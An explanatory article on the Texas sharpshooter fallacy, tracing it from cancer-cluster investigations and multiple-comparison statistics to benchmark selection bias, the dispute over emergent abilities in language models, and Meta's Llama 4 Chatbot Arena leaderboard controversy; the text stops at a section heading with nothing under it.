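# The Texas sharpshooter fallacy in claims about AI benchmarks and emergent abilities

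## What the Texas sharpshooter fallacy is and how large an error it makes

The Texas sharpshooter fallacy is the mistake of choosing a target after seeing where the shots landed, and then counting the hits as evidence of skill. The name comes from a joke about a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, paints a bull's-eye around each bullet hole and invites the neighbours to admire his aim. Every hole is in the middle of a target, but that would be true wherever the bullets had landed. Epidemiologists named the mistake while arguing about clusters of disease. The same mistake can occur in claims about artificial intelligence when someone decides which test scores matter after seeing them.

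Nobody knows who first told the story. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter*, a 2018 blog post, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers traced it to the English logician John Venn. In Venn's version, from 1866, a man chalks a target round a bullet hole in a door and boasts that he made the shot from a hundred yards. Six years after the post, a reader sent Wagenmakers an older candidate. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter II*, he instead favored Jacob ben Wolf Kranz (1741–1804), a Jewish preacher known as the Dubner Maggid. When people asked Kranz how he always seemed to have a parable that fitted the occasion, he told them about a boy who shot arrows into trees and then drew targets round them. The attribution rests on a Hebrew book first printed in 1856, half a century after Kranz died, and Wagenmakers suspects that several people invented the story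 independently.

The Texan appears later, in a 1977 article on Hodgkin's disease by the epidemiologist Seymour Grufferman, quoted in *Texas Sharpshooter Fallacy*, an online collection of early print uses. Grufferman was referring to reports of leukemia clusters in which investigators noticed two or more cases in one place, then picked the period and area that made the cases look most concentrated. The phrase "Texas sharpshooter effect" was in print by 1982, and "Texas sharpshooter fallacy" by 1992.

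### Cancer clusters

Gawande (1999), in *The Cancer-Cluster Myth*, an article for The New Yorker, brought the phrase to general readers. One of his cases is McFarland, a farming town of 6,400 people in California. A woman whose child had cancer learned of four other children with cancer within a few blocks of her home. Doctors then found six more in the town, and the childhood-cancer rate came out at four times the expected figure. Suspicion fell on pesticides in the wells, and lawsuits against six chemical companies followed. (Counts vary: Straight Statistics' *Disease clusters* has thirteen cases between 1984 and 1989.)

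Eleven children with cancer is a lot for such a town, but they had nine different kinds of cancer, which makes a single cause unlikely, and nobody had picked out McFarland before the cases appeared. Raymond Neutra, then California's chief environmental health investigator, expected that with a registry of eighty cancers, 2,750 of the state's 5,000 census tracts would show a statistically significant excess of some cancer by chance alone. An excess is statistically significant if chance would rarely produce it in any one test. Boundaries matter too, and San Diego County's *Cancer clusters* warns that enlarging or shrinking the area can make a cluster look more or less likely.

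Kennedy (1999), in *The New Yorker ignores leukemia in Woburn*, objected that Gawande's argument left out Woburn, Massachusetts, where 21 children developed leukemia between 1969 and 1986, again about four times the expected number. A later study gives the objection some support. It found that leukemia risk in Woburn rose with the mother's potential exposure to contaminated water during pregnancy, though with very wide margins of error.

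That study appears in *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012), a review of 428 state and federal investigations since 1990 covering 567 cancers of concern. The reviewers generally counted a cluster as confirmed only if the rate was significantly high for the cancer and the group of people named in the original complaint, which at least stops investigators from changing either one during the inquiry. They had to use a looser rule for Texas. They confirmed an increase for 72 of the 567 cancers. Investigators linked three of those to a suspected exposure, and they found a clear cause in only one investigation.

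A cluster may have a real cause even if the target was painted around it afterwards, but the surprise of finding the cluster no longer counts as evidence for one. Some effects are so large that it doesn't matter when the target was painted. Gawande reports that in the Turkish village of Karain, the rate of the lung cancer mesothelioma was more than seven thousand times the expected rate, and scientists traced it to a mineral in the soil.

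### False alarms in many tests

Neutra's figure is an instance of the multiple comparisons problem: someone who makes many tests at once will find some results striking by chance. Suppose that each test has a probability a of raising a false alarm when nothing is going on. One test stays quiet with probability 1 − a, and k independent tests all stay quiet with probability (1 − a)^k. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

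1 − (1 − a)^k.

If there are no real effects, 20 independent tests at the customary 5% level have a 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, chance of producing at least one false positive. Gawande does not give the significance level behind Neutra's estimate of 2,750 out of 5,000, which is 55%, but 1% fits it well, because 80 tests at that level give 1 − 0.99^80, also 55%.

The formula assumes independent tests. When tests overlap, their false alarms tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one is usually lower. The expected number of false alarms is still k times a, or one for 20 tests at 5%. The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must then pass at 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm drops to just under 5%.

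### Language models and the best of several scores

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. It writes its answers one token at a time. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems. A metric is the rule that turns the answers into a number. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. The score also depends on the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and number of attempts the tester uses to run the model. Before release, a developer often has several variants of a model and dozens of benchmarks to run them on, and so can choose among many results after seeing them. Critics have found this kind of choice behind claims that large models show sudden "emergent abilities"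 and behind the leaderboard debut of Meta's Llama 4 model in 2025.

Publishing only the best of several benchmark scores can inflate the result by a few percentage points. Any benchmark score contains some luck, because the questions are a small sample of all those the tester could have asked. If a model would answer 70% of such questions correctly in the long run, its score on a 500-question test has a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. If a developer builds ten variants, all with a true accuracy of 70%, tests each on its own 500 questions and publishes the best score, that score will be about 73.2% on average. The extra 3.2 points come entirely from selecting the highest score.

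When N equally good candidates are measured independently, the highest score overstates the true value by about the standard error times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates these maxima. For a true accuracy of 70%, the resulting errors are as follows.

| Candidates | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Overstatement with 500 questions | Overstatement with 5,000 questions |
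|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |

The error grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from ten variants to a hundred adds only about one standard error, while using ten times as many questions cuts the error by more than two thirds. On a small benchmark, this kind of selection can easily produce a lead of two or three points, but not plausibly one of twenty.

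In practice the error is often smaller than the table suggests. Variants usually face the same questions, so an easy set raises all their scores, and only luck that differs between them can affect which one wins. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the error falls from 3.2 points to 2.2. Variants also tend to differ in real ability. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) then gives the overstatement as (1 − h²) × σ × κ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the expected maximum from the table, and h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. If real differences and noise are equally large in the example of ten variants, the winner leads the average by about 4.5 points, and half of that lead is real. Picking the top scorer is then sensible, but it is a mistake to quote its winning score as an estimate of its ability.

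This error can occur with only one candidate if the developer reports only apparent gains. Suppose a change makes a model 2 points worse, and the test has a standard error of 2 points. The change will look like an improvement about one time in six. In those cases, by the same paper's calculation, the measurement is about 3 points too high on average, so the developer will report an average gain of about 1 point for a change that made the model worse.

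*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that selection inflated one score on a real leaderboard by 0.9 percentage points, and adjusts the score to 78.3%. The paper also finds that, among models with the same true performance, scores near the top of the ranking tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low.

### Forking paths

Both calculations require the number of tries, which is often unknown. Bayesian Spectacles contrasts the Texan with an archer in Cicero, who shoots at a fixed mark all day and occasionally hits it. An onlooker could count the archer's arrows. The Texan may fire only once, and the relevant count for him is the number of places on the barn where he would have been willing to paint a target.

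Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that honest researchers often commit the Texas sharpshooter fallacy even though they run only one analysis, because they would have run a different one had the data come out differently. Their invented example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a mathematics test when its problems concern health care or the military. The theory is only that context matters. An effect among men alone would fit it, since men could be said to be more ideological, and so would an effect among women alone, since women could be said to be more sensitive to context. Either finding would seem to follow from the theory, so the researcher would never feel that they had searched for it.

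Gelman and Loken's real examples include two psychology papers from 2013, both in the same journal and both about behaviour over the menstrual cycle. One, on wearing red or pink, compared days 6–14 with all other days and reported an effect across all women. The other, on voting, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, dropped the remaining days, and reported a difference between single and married women. Both results were statistically significant. Gelman and Loken accepted the clothing researchers' statement that they had not searched the data for a significant result, but still argued that the significance levels meant little, because different data would have led to other reasonable choices of analysis.

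The psychologist Norbert Kerr named a related practice in reporting results. *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", defines it as presenting a hypothesis that the results suggested as if it had come first. Kerr listed twelve possible harms, including that chance findings become accepted as theory and that readers never learn what failed. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes all twelve. In his example, a study finds better mood in students who ate an apple a day, and the researcher then discovers earlier work linking vitamin C to mood. Rubin argues that readers can judge the vitamin C hypothesis on that earlier work alone and then count the new result in its favour, regardless of when the researcher thought of the hypothesis.

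This is a better defense of the hypothesis than of the test. Rubin's imaginary researcher measured several outcomes and might well have found a vitamin to explain whichever one changed. A reader who is told only about mood can't correct for the others.

### When choosing afterwards is legitimate

Forming a theory after looking at data is a normal way to make discoveries, provided that the theory is then tested on data that did not suggest it. In the late 1960s the pathologist Arthur Herbst came across eight young women with a cancer that doctors had never seen at their age. He used these cases to link the cancer to DES, a drug that the women's mothers had taken to prevent miscarriage, and later studies of other cases confirmed the link.

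The second step can also fail to confirm the first result. Gelman and Loken describe a team that found a large, significant relationship between political attitudes and perceptual judgment. Before publishing, the team repeated the study with a new sample and chose its analysis in advance. If the first estimate had been right, the repeat would have had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect. It found no significant effect. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a result at least as strong 59% of the time.

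In pre-registration, researchers publicly state what they will measure and how they will judge it before anyone knows the results. Gelman and Loken recommend it where new data are easy to collect, but they considered it hardly possible for most of their own work, which uses election and survey data that they and others already know well. For that work, they would rather analyse every relevant comparison than only the one that stands out. New data are usually easier to collect for benchmarks, so a developer can choose the best of ten variants on one set of questions and then test it on a new set. The second score has no selection bias, as long as the developer publishes it regardless of the result.

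### Two other faults

A score can also mislead because the test questions were in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Contamination changes the model's answers, whereas post-hoc selection changes only which results the public sees. A developer can prevent contamination by keeping the questions private, but *SOTA or Luck?* points out that the bias from selection comes from sampling noise and persists on private benchmarks. Selection among noisy scores rarely adds more than a few standard errors, and it adds less on longer tests, while a model that has memorised the answers can score 100% on a test of any length.

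Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes a measure that stops tracking what it was meant to represent once people optimise for it. A developer might train a model on exam-style problems until it does well even on exams it has never seen, while its usefulness for the work the exams were meant to represent hardly improves. A new exam would not reveal the problem, because the model would score highly again. Pre-registration would not reveal it either, because the developer named the target in advance and met it.

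## Emergent abilities: the 2022 claims, the 2023 rebuttal and the evidence since

Researchers disagree about whether language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow, or whether the choice of metric makes gradual progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays at the level of random guessing and then rises steeply. Scale means the amount of computation used in training or the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

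"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" took its examples from results already published. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could hardly add three-digit numbers until it had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a vocabulary test called Word in Context, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training method was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test at 540 billion parameters, without the major architectural changes they had suggested.

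Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. This worried safety researchers, because tests on a small model might not reveal what a larger one could do. Wei and colleagues mentioned inadvertent deception and harmful content among the risks that might appear only in future models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that even members of Congress had discussed emergent capabilities, often with some confusion about what the term meant.

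### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Let p be the per-token probability, meaning the chance that a model gets one token of the right answer correct. In their illustration, p rises smoothly with the number of parameters N:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0.

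Now suppose that the right answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match, which gives a point only if every token is correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is about p^L. Token edit distance instead counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and it comes to about L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give these results:

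| Per-token probability p | Exact match, p^5 | Token edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.2 to 0.5 removes an average of 1.5 errors from a five-token answer, as does raising it from 0.5 to 0.8. But under exact match, the first improvement adds 3 percentage points and the second adds 30. This calculation assumes that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false, but the curves it produces look much like the published ones.

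Short tests make the effect worse. A model with p = 0.2 gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so on a test of 1,000 questions it will probably score zero and seem to lack the ability altogether.

Multiple-choice questions need a slightly different argument, because the answer may be only one token long. The usual metric gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. If that probability rises from 49% to 51% on a question with two options, the score goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, would improve only from 0.26 to 0.24.

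### Rescoring the old results

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3, using the four versions then available from OpenAI, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped, but when they scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with size.

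They then went back to exact match and generated more test problems. Even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts. This is the more persuasive result because it didn't require a change of metric, but four models give few points for judging whether a curve is smooth.

Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Emergent abilities, identified by an automatic measure of sudden improvement, appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases on it. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. In a more direct test, they used the Brier score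 to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, and the jumps disappeared.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, certain cutoffs made the ability to reconstruct images seem to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect by requiring a model to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. These experiments show that researchers can make an ability look emergent by choosing how to measure it, but not that anyone had done so with language models.

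Schaeffer and colleagues claimed less in the paper they published at the NeurIPS conference than in their preprint. In the preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published version, they wrote that it may be responsible for some of them and that others might be genuine. In both versions, they denied that their argument "should be interpreted as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities".

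### Which part of this is the Texas sharpshooter fallacy?

Using a metric that makes gradual improvement look sudden is not post-hoc selection if the benchmark fixed that metric before anyone looked for jumps. MMLU, for example, used multiple-choice accuracy from its release, well before the 2022 paper. The scores are also accurate, since a model scoring 33% gets a third of the answers right. The possible mistake is to infer from a jump in the score that something changed suddenly inside the model.

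Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that claims of emergence may not have allowed for multiple comparisons, a criticism that does fit the fallacy. In the preprint, they estimate that BIG-Bench has about a million combinations of task, metric and model family, but their figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families multiply to 88,000. The published version repeats the error. Even 88,000 is probably too high, because 40 is roughly the number of metrics in the whole benchmark and few tasks are likely to use them all.

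The correction makes little difference to the argument. If one combination in a thousand jumped by luck, 88,000 of them would still produce about 88 false discoveries. But luck can't explain the best-known cases. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points, and even a 5-point gain would be far larger than chance could explain. Luck is a more plausible explanation for jumps on small BIG-Bench tasks with noisy scores.

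Critics of emergence could make the same mistake in reverse. Some rescaling will turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line, so anyone who sees a jump and then looks for a metric that smooths it out can expect to find one. Schaeffer and colleagues did choose their metrics after others had reported the jumps, but they derived the effect of edit distance from a mathematical model whose other predictions, such as the one about larger test sets, came true. The Brier score was already one of BIG-Bench's metrics, but it turned out to be a weaker choice.

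### Exact answers and thresholds

Wei and colleagues had already raised the objection about metrics themselves in 2022. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability of the right answer improved in small models while their scores stayed flat. They considered the choice of metric an incomplete explanation, partly because it did not let them predict when the scores would rise.

Wei replied in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that people often want exactly correct answers. If someone asks for 15 + 23, the answer should be 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and not very useful. Exact correctness also matters for some of the dangers that worried safety researchers. An attack program that is 95% correct may not run, so a sudden rise in fully working programs would matter even if p had risen smoothly.

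Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be valuable if it could predict the jumps in exact match, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with roughly a thousandth of the computation, whereas other behaviors were unpredictable even from models trained with half the computation. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and falls as p rises. The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the abilities are "still unpredictable", because the paper doesn't explain which metrics will jump or when.

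Wei also pointed to tasks where scores jump even under metrics that give partial credit, and to others where performance worsens with scale before improving. The p^L argument cannot explain a dip, because exact match rises whenever p rises.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, carried out 28 smaller training runs, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss performed about equally well regardless of size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss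 fell to about 2.2, then rose.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on MMLU and its Chinese equivalent with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but this was misleading, because a model can improve its score without learning anything about the questions. On four-option questions, a model that always picks option A with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, and lower is better. Du and colleagues then applied this reasoning to the LaMDA results. Assuming that the 2023 paper divided its scores by the number of options, they found that only the largest model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks shown. The smooth curves therefore seem to show smaller models becoming less overconfident, rather than learning the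 task.

This is good evidence against the claim that continuous metrics always remove emergence. But Du and colleagues describe scores as climbing gradually above the threshold, so the curve bends there rather than jumping. The result also doesn't limit emergence to large models, because a smaller model with enough training can reach the same loss. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training data and tokenizer.

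### Why smooth probabilities don't make scores predictable

Schaeffer, who led the "Mirage" paper, later worked with Schoelkopf and other colleagues and found a reason why smoother metrics may not help with forecasting (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, followed each question from the raw probability of the correct answer to the final score, and checked at each step how closely the result tracked training compute.

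The raw probability of the correct option tracked training compute well. On ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared the correct option with the wrong ones, and it fell further when they converted the result to accuracy. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not restore the correlation.

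Suppose that as a model grows, the probability it assigns to the correct answer rises from 1% to 2%, while the probability it assigns to one wrong answer rises from 0.8% to 3%. The model has become better at predicting the correct answer but now gets the question wrong. Forecasting its score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Averaging over thousands of questions may cancel some of this noise, but the finding supports Wei and Li on predictability, even if every underlying probability changes smoothly.

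### Does the per-token probability itself jump?

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the premise that p rises smoothly. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved throughout training, and studied five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different random starting values. The tasks were simple, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers.

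They measured p directly. It stayed very low for much of training and then shot up between one saved copy and the next. The timing varied at random between runs, although larger models learned earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learned. The jumps coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. When the researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a jump and imposed them on the copy from just before it, they recovered most of the improvement.

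Changing the metric won't smooth these jumps away, because they occur in the quantity assumed to be smooth in the 2023 argument. Overall loss can still fall smoothly if a model makes many such jumps at different times. But these jumps occurred during training, in small models and on elementary tasks, and the paper's four tasks can't show how common they are.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that random variation between training runs can also produce apparent jumps. They trained small models of each size from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that could do the task and another that mostly could not. The split persisted under a continuous measure based on the model's loss on the worst token in each answer.

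The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually as the models grew, but a graph with one run per size could show either a smooth rise or a sudden one, depending on the seed. Researchers usually have only one run per size because training large models is expensive, so a published jump may reflect the luck of a single run. If researchers highlight the graphs that jump, they commit the Texas sharpshooter fallacy in a way that a better metric won't fix. There was also one real threshold, a minimum number of layers or attention heads below which no run succeeded. Models had to be well above that minimum before most runs succeeded.

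Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a Qwen2.5 language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, some copies scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format, while others scored 25% or more. A version three times as large learned the format reliably. The experiment is fairly artificial, and much of the ability it measures is answering in the right format.

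Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to have found a sudden transition in a model with only 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. The evidence is weak. The transition appears only in measures they devised for the purpose, such as the average length of correctly spelled words, and not in the loss. They argue that the 2023 criticism does not apply because these measures are continuous, but the measures still rely on exact match, since a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. Several of the measures moved together, but they were all calculated from the same generated text, so they do not independently confirm one another.

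### Where the dispute stands

Researchers have not settled whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book from October 2026, still describes this as contested. Some of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. As *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out, several studies call an ability emergent because nobody explicitly trained the model for it, and such an ability could appear gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it is sudden under one metric and smooth under another.

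The "Mirage" paper is probably right about GPT-3's arithmetic and wrong if read as a general rule. Du and colleagues found a threshold that remains when the metric is changed, and in small models p itself can jump. It is much less clear whether large models gain important abilities suddenly as they grow, since nobody appears to have trained enough of them from different seeds to find out. The claim that scores are hard to predict has held up better than the claim that they rise suddenly. To refute the claim about prediction, someone would have to publish a forecast of a large model's benchmark scores before training it, and the forecast would have to be right on tasks where the smaller models were still guessing.

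## Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, Meta advertised its new language model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a different version's leaderboard score, which was misleading but not an example of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy. Later that month, researchers reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the same leaderboard before the launch. Publishing only the highest of those variants' scores would be an example of the fallacy, and much of the argument since then has been about how many points that could add.

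### How votes become scores

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The company that runs the site was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the rankings only if the user cast it before seeing the models' names.

A plain win rate would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for rating players from the results of paired contests. It gives each model i a strength θᵢ, such that

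P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings:

Arena score = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ θ.

Only differences between scores matter. A model that leads another by 400 points should win ten votes for every one it loses. With a lead of 100 points it should win 64% of votes, and with a lead of 17 points it should win 52%.

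### The launch

Meta said in its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (5 April 2025), that Maverick offered the best performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score was the second highest on the leaderboard. Meta released Maverick for anyone to download the same day.

The model that scored 1417 on Arena was not the one people could download. A news report, *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, recounts how AI researchers found this in the fine print of Meta's materials, which described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality". Meta had disclosed the substitution, but in a way that was easy to miss. One sentence in the launch post used the score of an "experimental chat version" to promote the downloadable model, and readers had to work out that the experimental version was not available. The post did not mention that Meta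 had tested other variants on Arena.

LMArena responded two days after the release, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy did not match what it expected of developers, and that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, added the public version to the site and promised to change its rules.

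The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the public version stood 32nd by 12 April. It cautioned that the differences between models were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. A low place on Arena therefore doesn't show that a model is bad at other work. *Llama 4 Maverick*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on an index the group computes from many benchmarks.

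A Meta spokesperson said that the company often explores variants of its models, and that the experimental one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied rumours that the company had trained its models on test sets, a practice known as contamination. The Arena score neither supports nor refutes those rumours, because Arena's users write their own prompts.

The accusation broadened in January 2026, when Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported. If one variant scores 80% on coding and 60% on mathematics, and another scores 60% and 80%, a developer who takes the better score on each benchmark can report 80% on both, which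 neither variant can achieve. Choosing variants after seeing the scores is post-hoc selection, and the resulting error can be much larger than sampling noise would allow.

LeCun's remark is suggestive but not strong evidence, because he has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving the company on poor terms. Meta's own documents confirm the practice only for the Arena score.

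### The private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Arena data from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few contests, and learned from Arena's organisers that some developers were testing several variants privately.

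To count these variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta and 10 to Google, plus another 16 to Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. The method is approximate because models can be wrong about their origins. For example, some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by name.

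Arena gave developers the results of these tests privately, and they did not have to publish them. Meta could therefore have tested 27 variants and revealed only the best score. Singh and colleagues never saw the variants' scores, which remain unpublished, so nobody outside Meta and Arena can tell whether Meta chose the top scorer, how far ahead it was, or how much of its lead was luck.

The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025), who considers Arena one of the best leaderboards for language models, compared the practice to running an experiment with 1,000 random seeds and reporting only the best result. The comparison is exact only if the variants are equally good.

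### How many points can private testing add?

Singh and colleagues simulated votes on imaginary model variants with an average true score of 1200, computed the variants' Arena scores and recorded the highest. The more variants they tested, the higher the best score tended to be. In another simulation, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a rival by testing several variants while the rival submitted only one.

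The May 2025 version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two incompatible figures for the gain. A summary box puts it at about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text and an appendix put it at about 50 points for 20. The smaller figure fits the formula in the appendix, so the larger one is probably left over from an earlier draft. Neither the abstract published for the NeurIPS conference nor Singh and colleagues' conference slides give a figure for the gain.

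Arena replied that the size of the gain depended entirely on the researchers' arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores would vary. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the more important objection that the simulation combined real differences between variants with luck in the voting. Benchmarks are meant partly to help developers find their best model, so only the gain from luck counts as an error. Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants, starting from real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

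The appendix to the May version separates luck from real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues calculate that choosing the highest-scoring of 50 identical variants, with 3,000 votes each, produces a gain of about 18 points. The gain reaches 56 points only if the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an assumption for which they offer no evidence. They consider differing variants more realistic, which is surely right, but then part of the 56 points reflects choosing a better variant and isn't error.

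Even 18 points is slightly too high. The appendix approximates the expected maximum of N draws by √(2 ln N), which gives 2.80 standard errors for 50 variants, but the correct value is 2.25. That lowers the gain to about 14 points, close to Arena's 11, so the two sides nearly agree on how much luck adds to the score.

The table applies the same correction to other cases. It uses the appendix's estimate that, with evenly matched opponents, a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points.

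| Identical variants tested | Overstatement with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each | With 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

As with benchmark scores, real differences between variants make the error smaller. Under the assumption behind the 56-point figure, and with the corrected maximum, the best of 50 variants would score about 47 points above the average true score. Only about 4 of those points would come from luck, and the other 43 would be a real advantage with Arena's voters. Arena is right that this advantage is not a statistical error, provided that the developer releases the winning variant.

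### The same model, submitted twice

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also tested Arena directly by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. Each interval extended about 20 points in either direction. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the ratings of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time. The trial gives no reason to think anything is wrong with Arena's ratings.

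But the objection doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the better of two scores benefits from noise. The best estimate for both copies is the average of their scores, about 1060. A developer who withheld the lower score and published 1069 would overstate the model by 8 or 9 points, and readers couldn't tell from the confidence interval beside the score.

In a second trial, the researchers submitted two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Noise alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so one variant was probably better than the other, at least to Arena's voters.

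### Do fresh votes remove the error?

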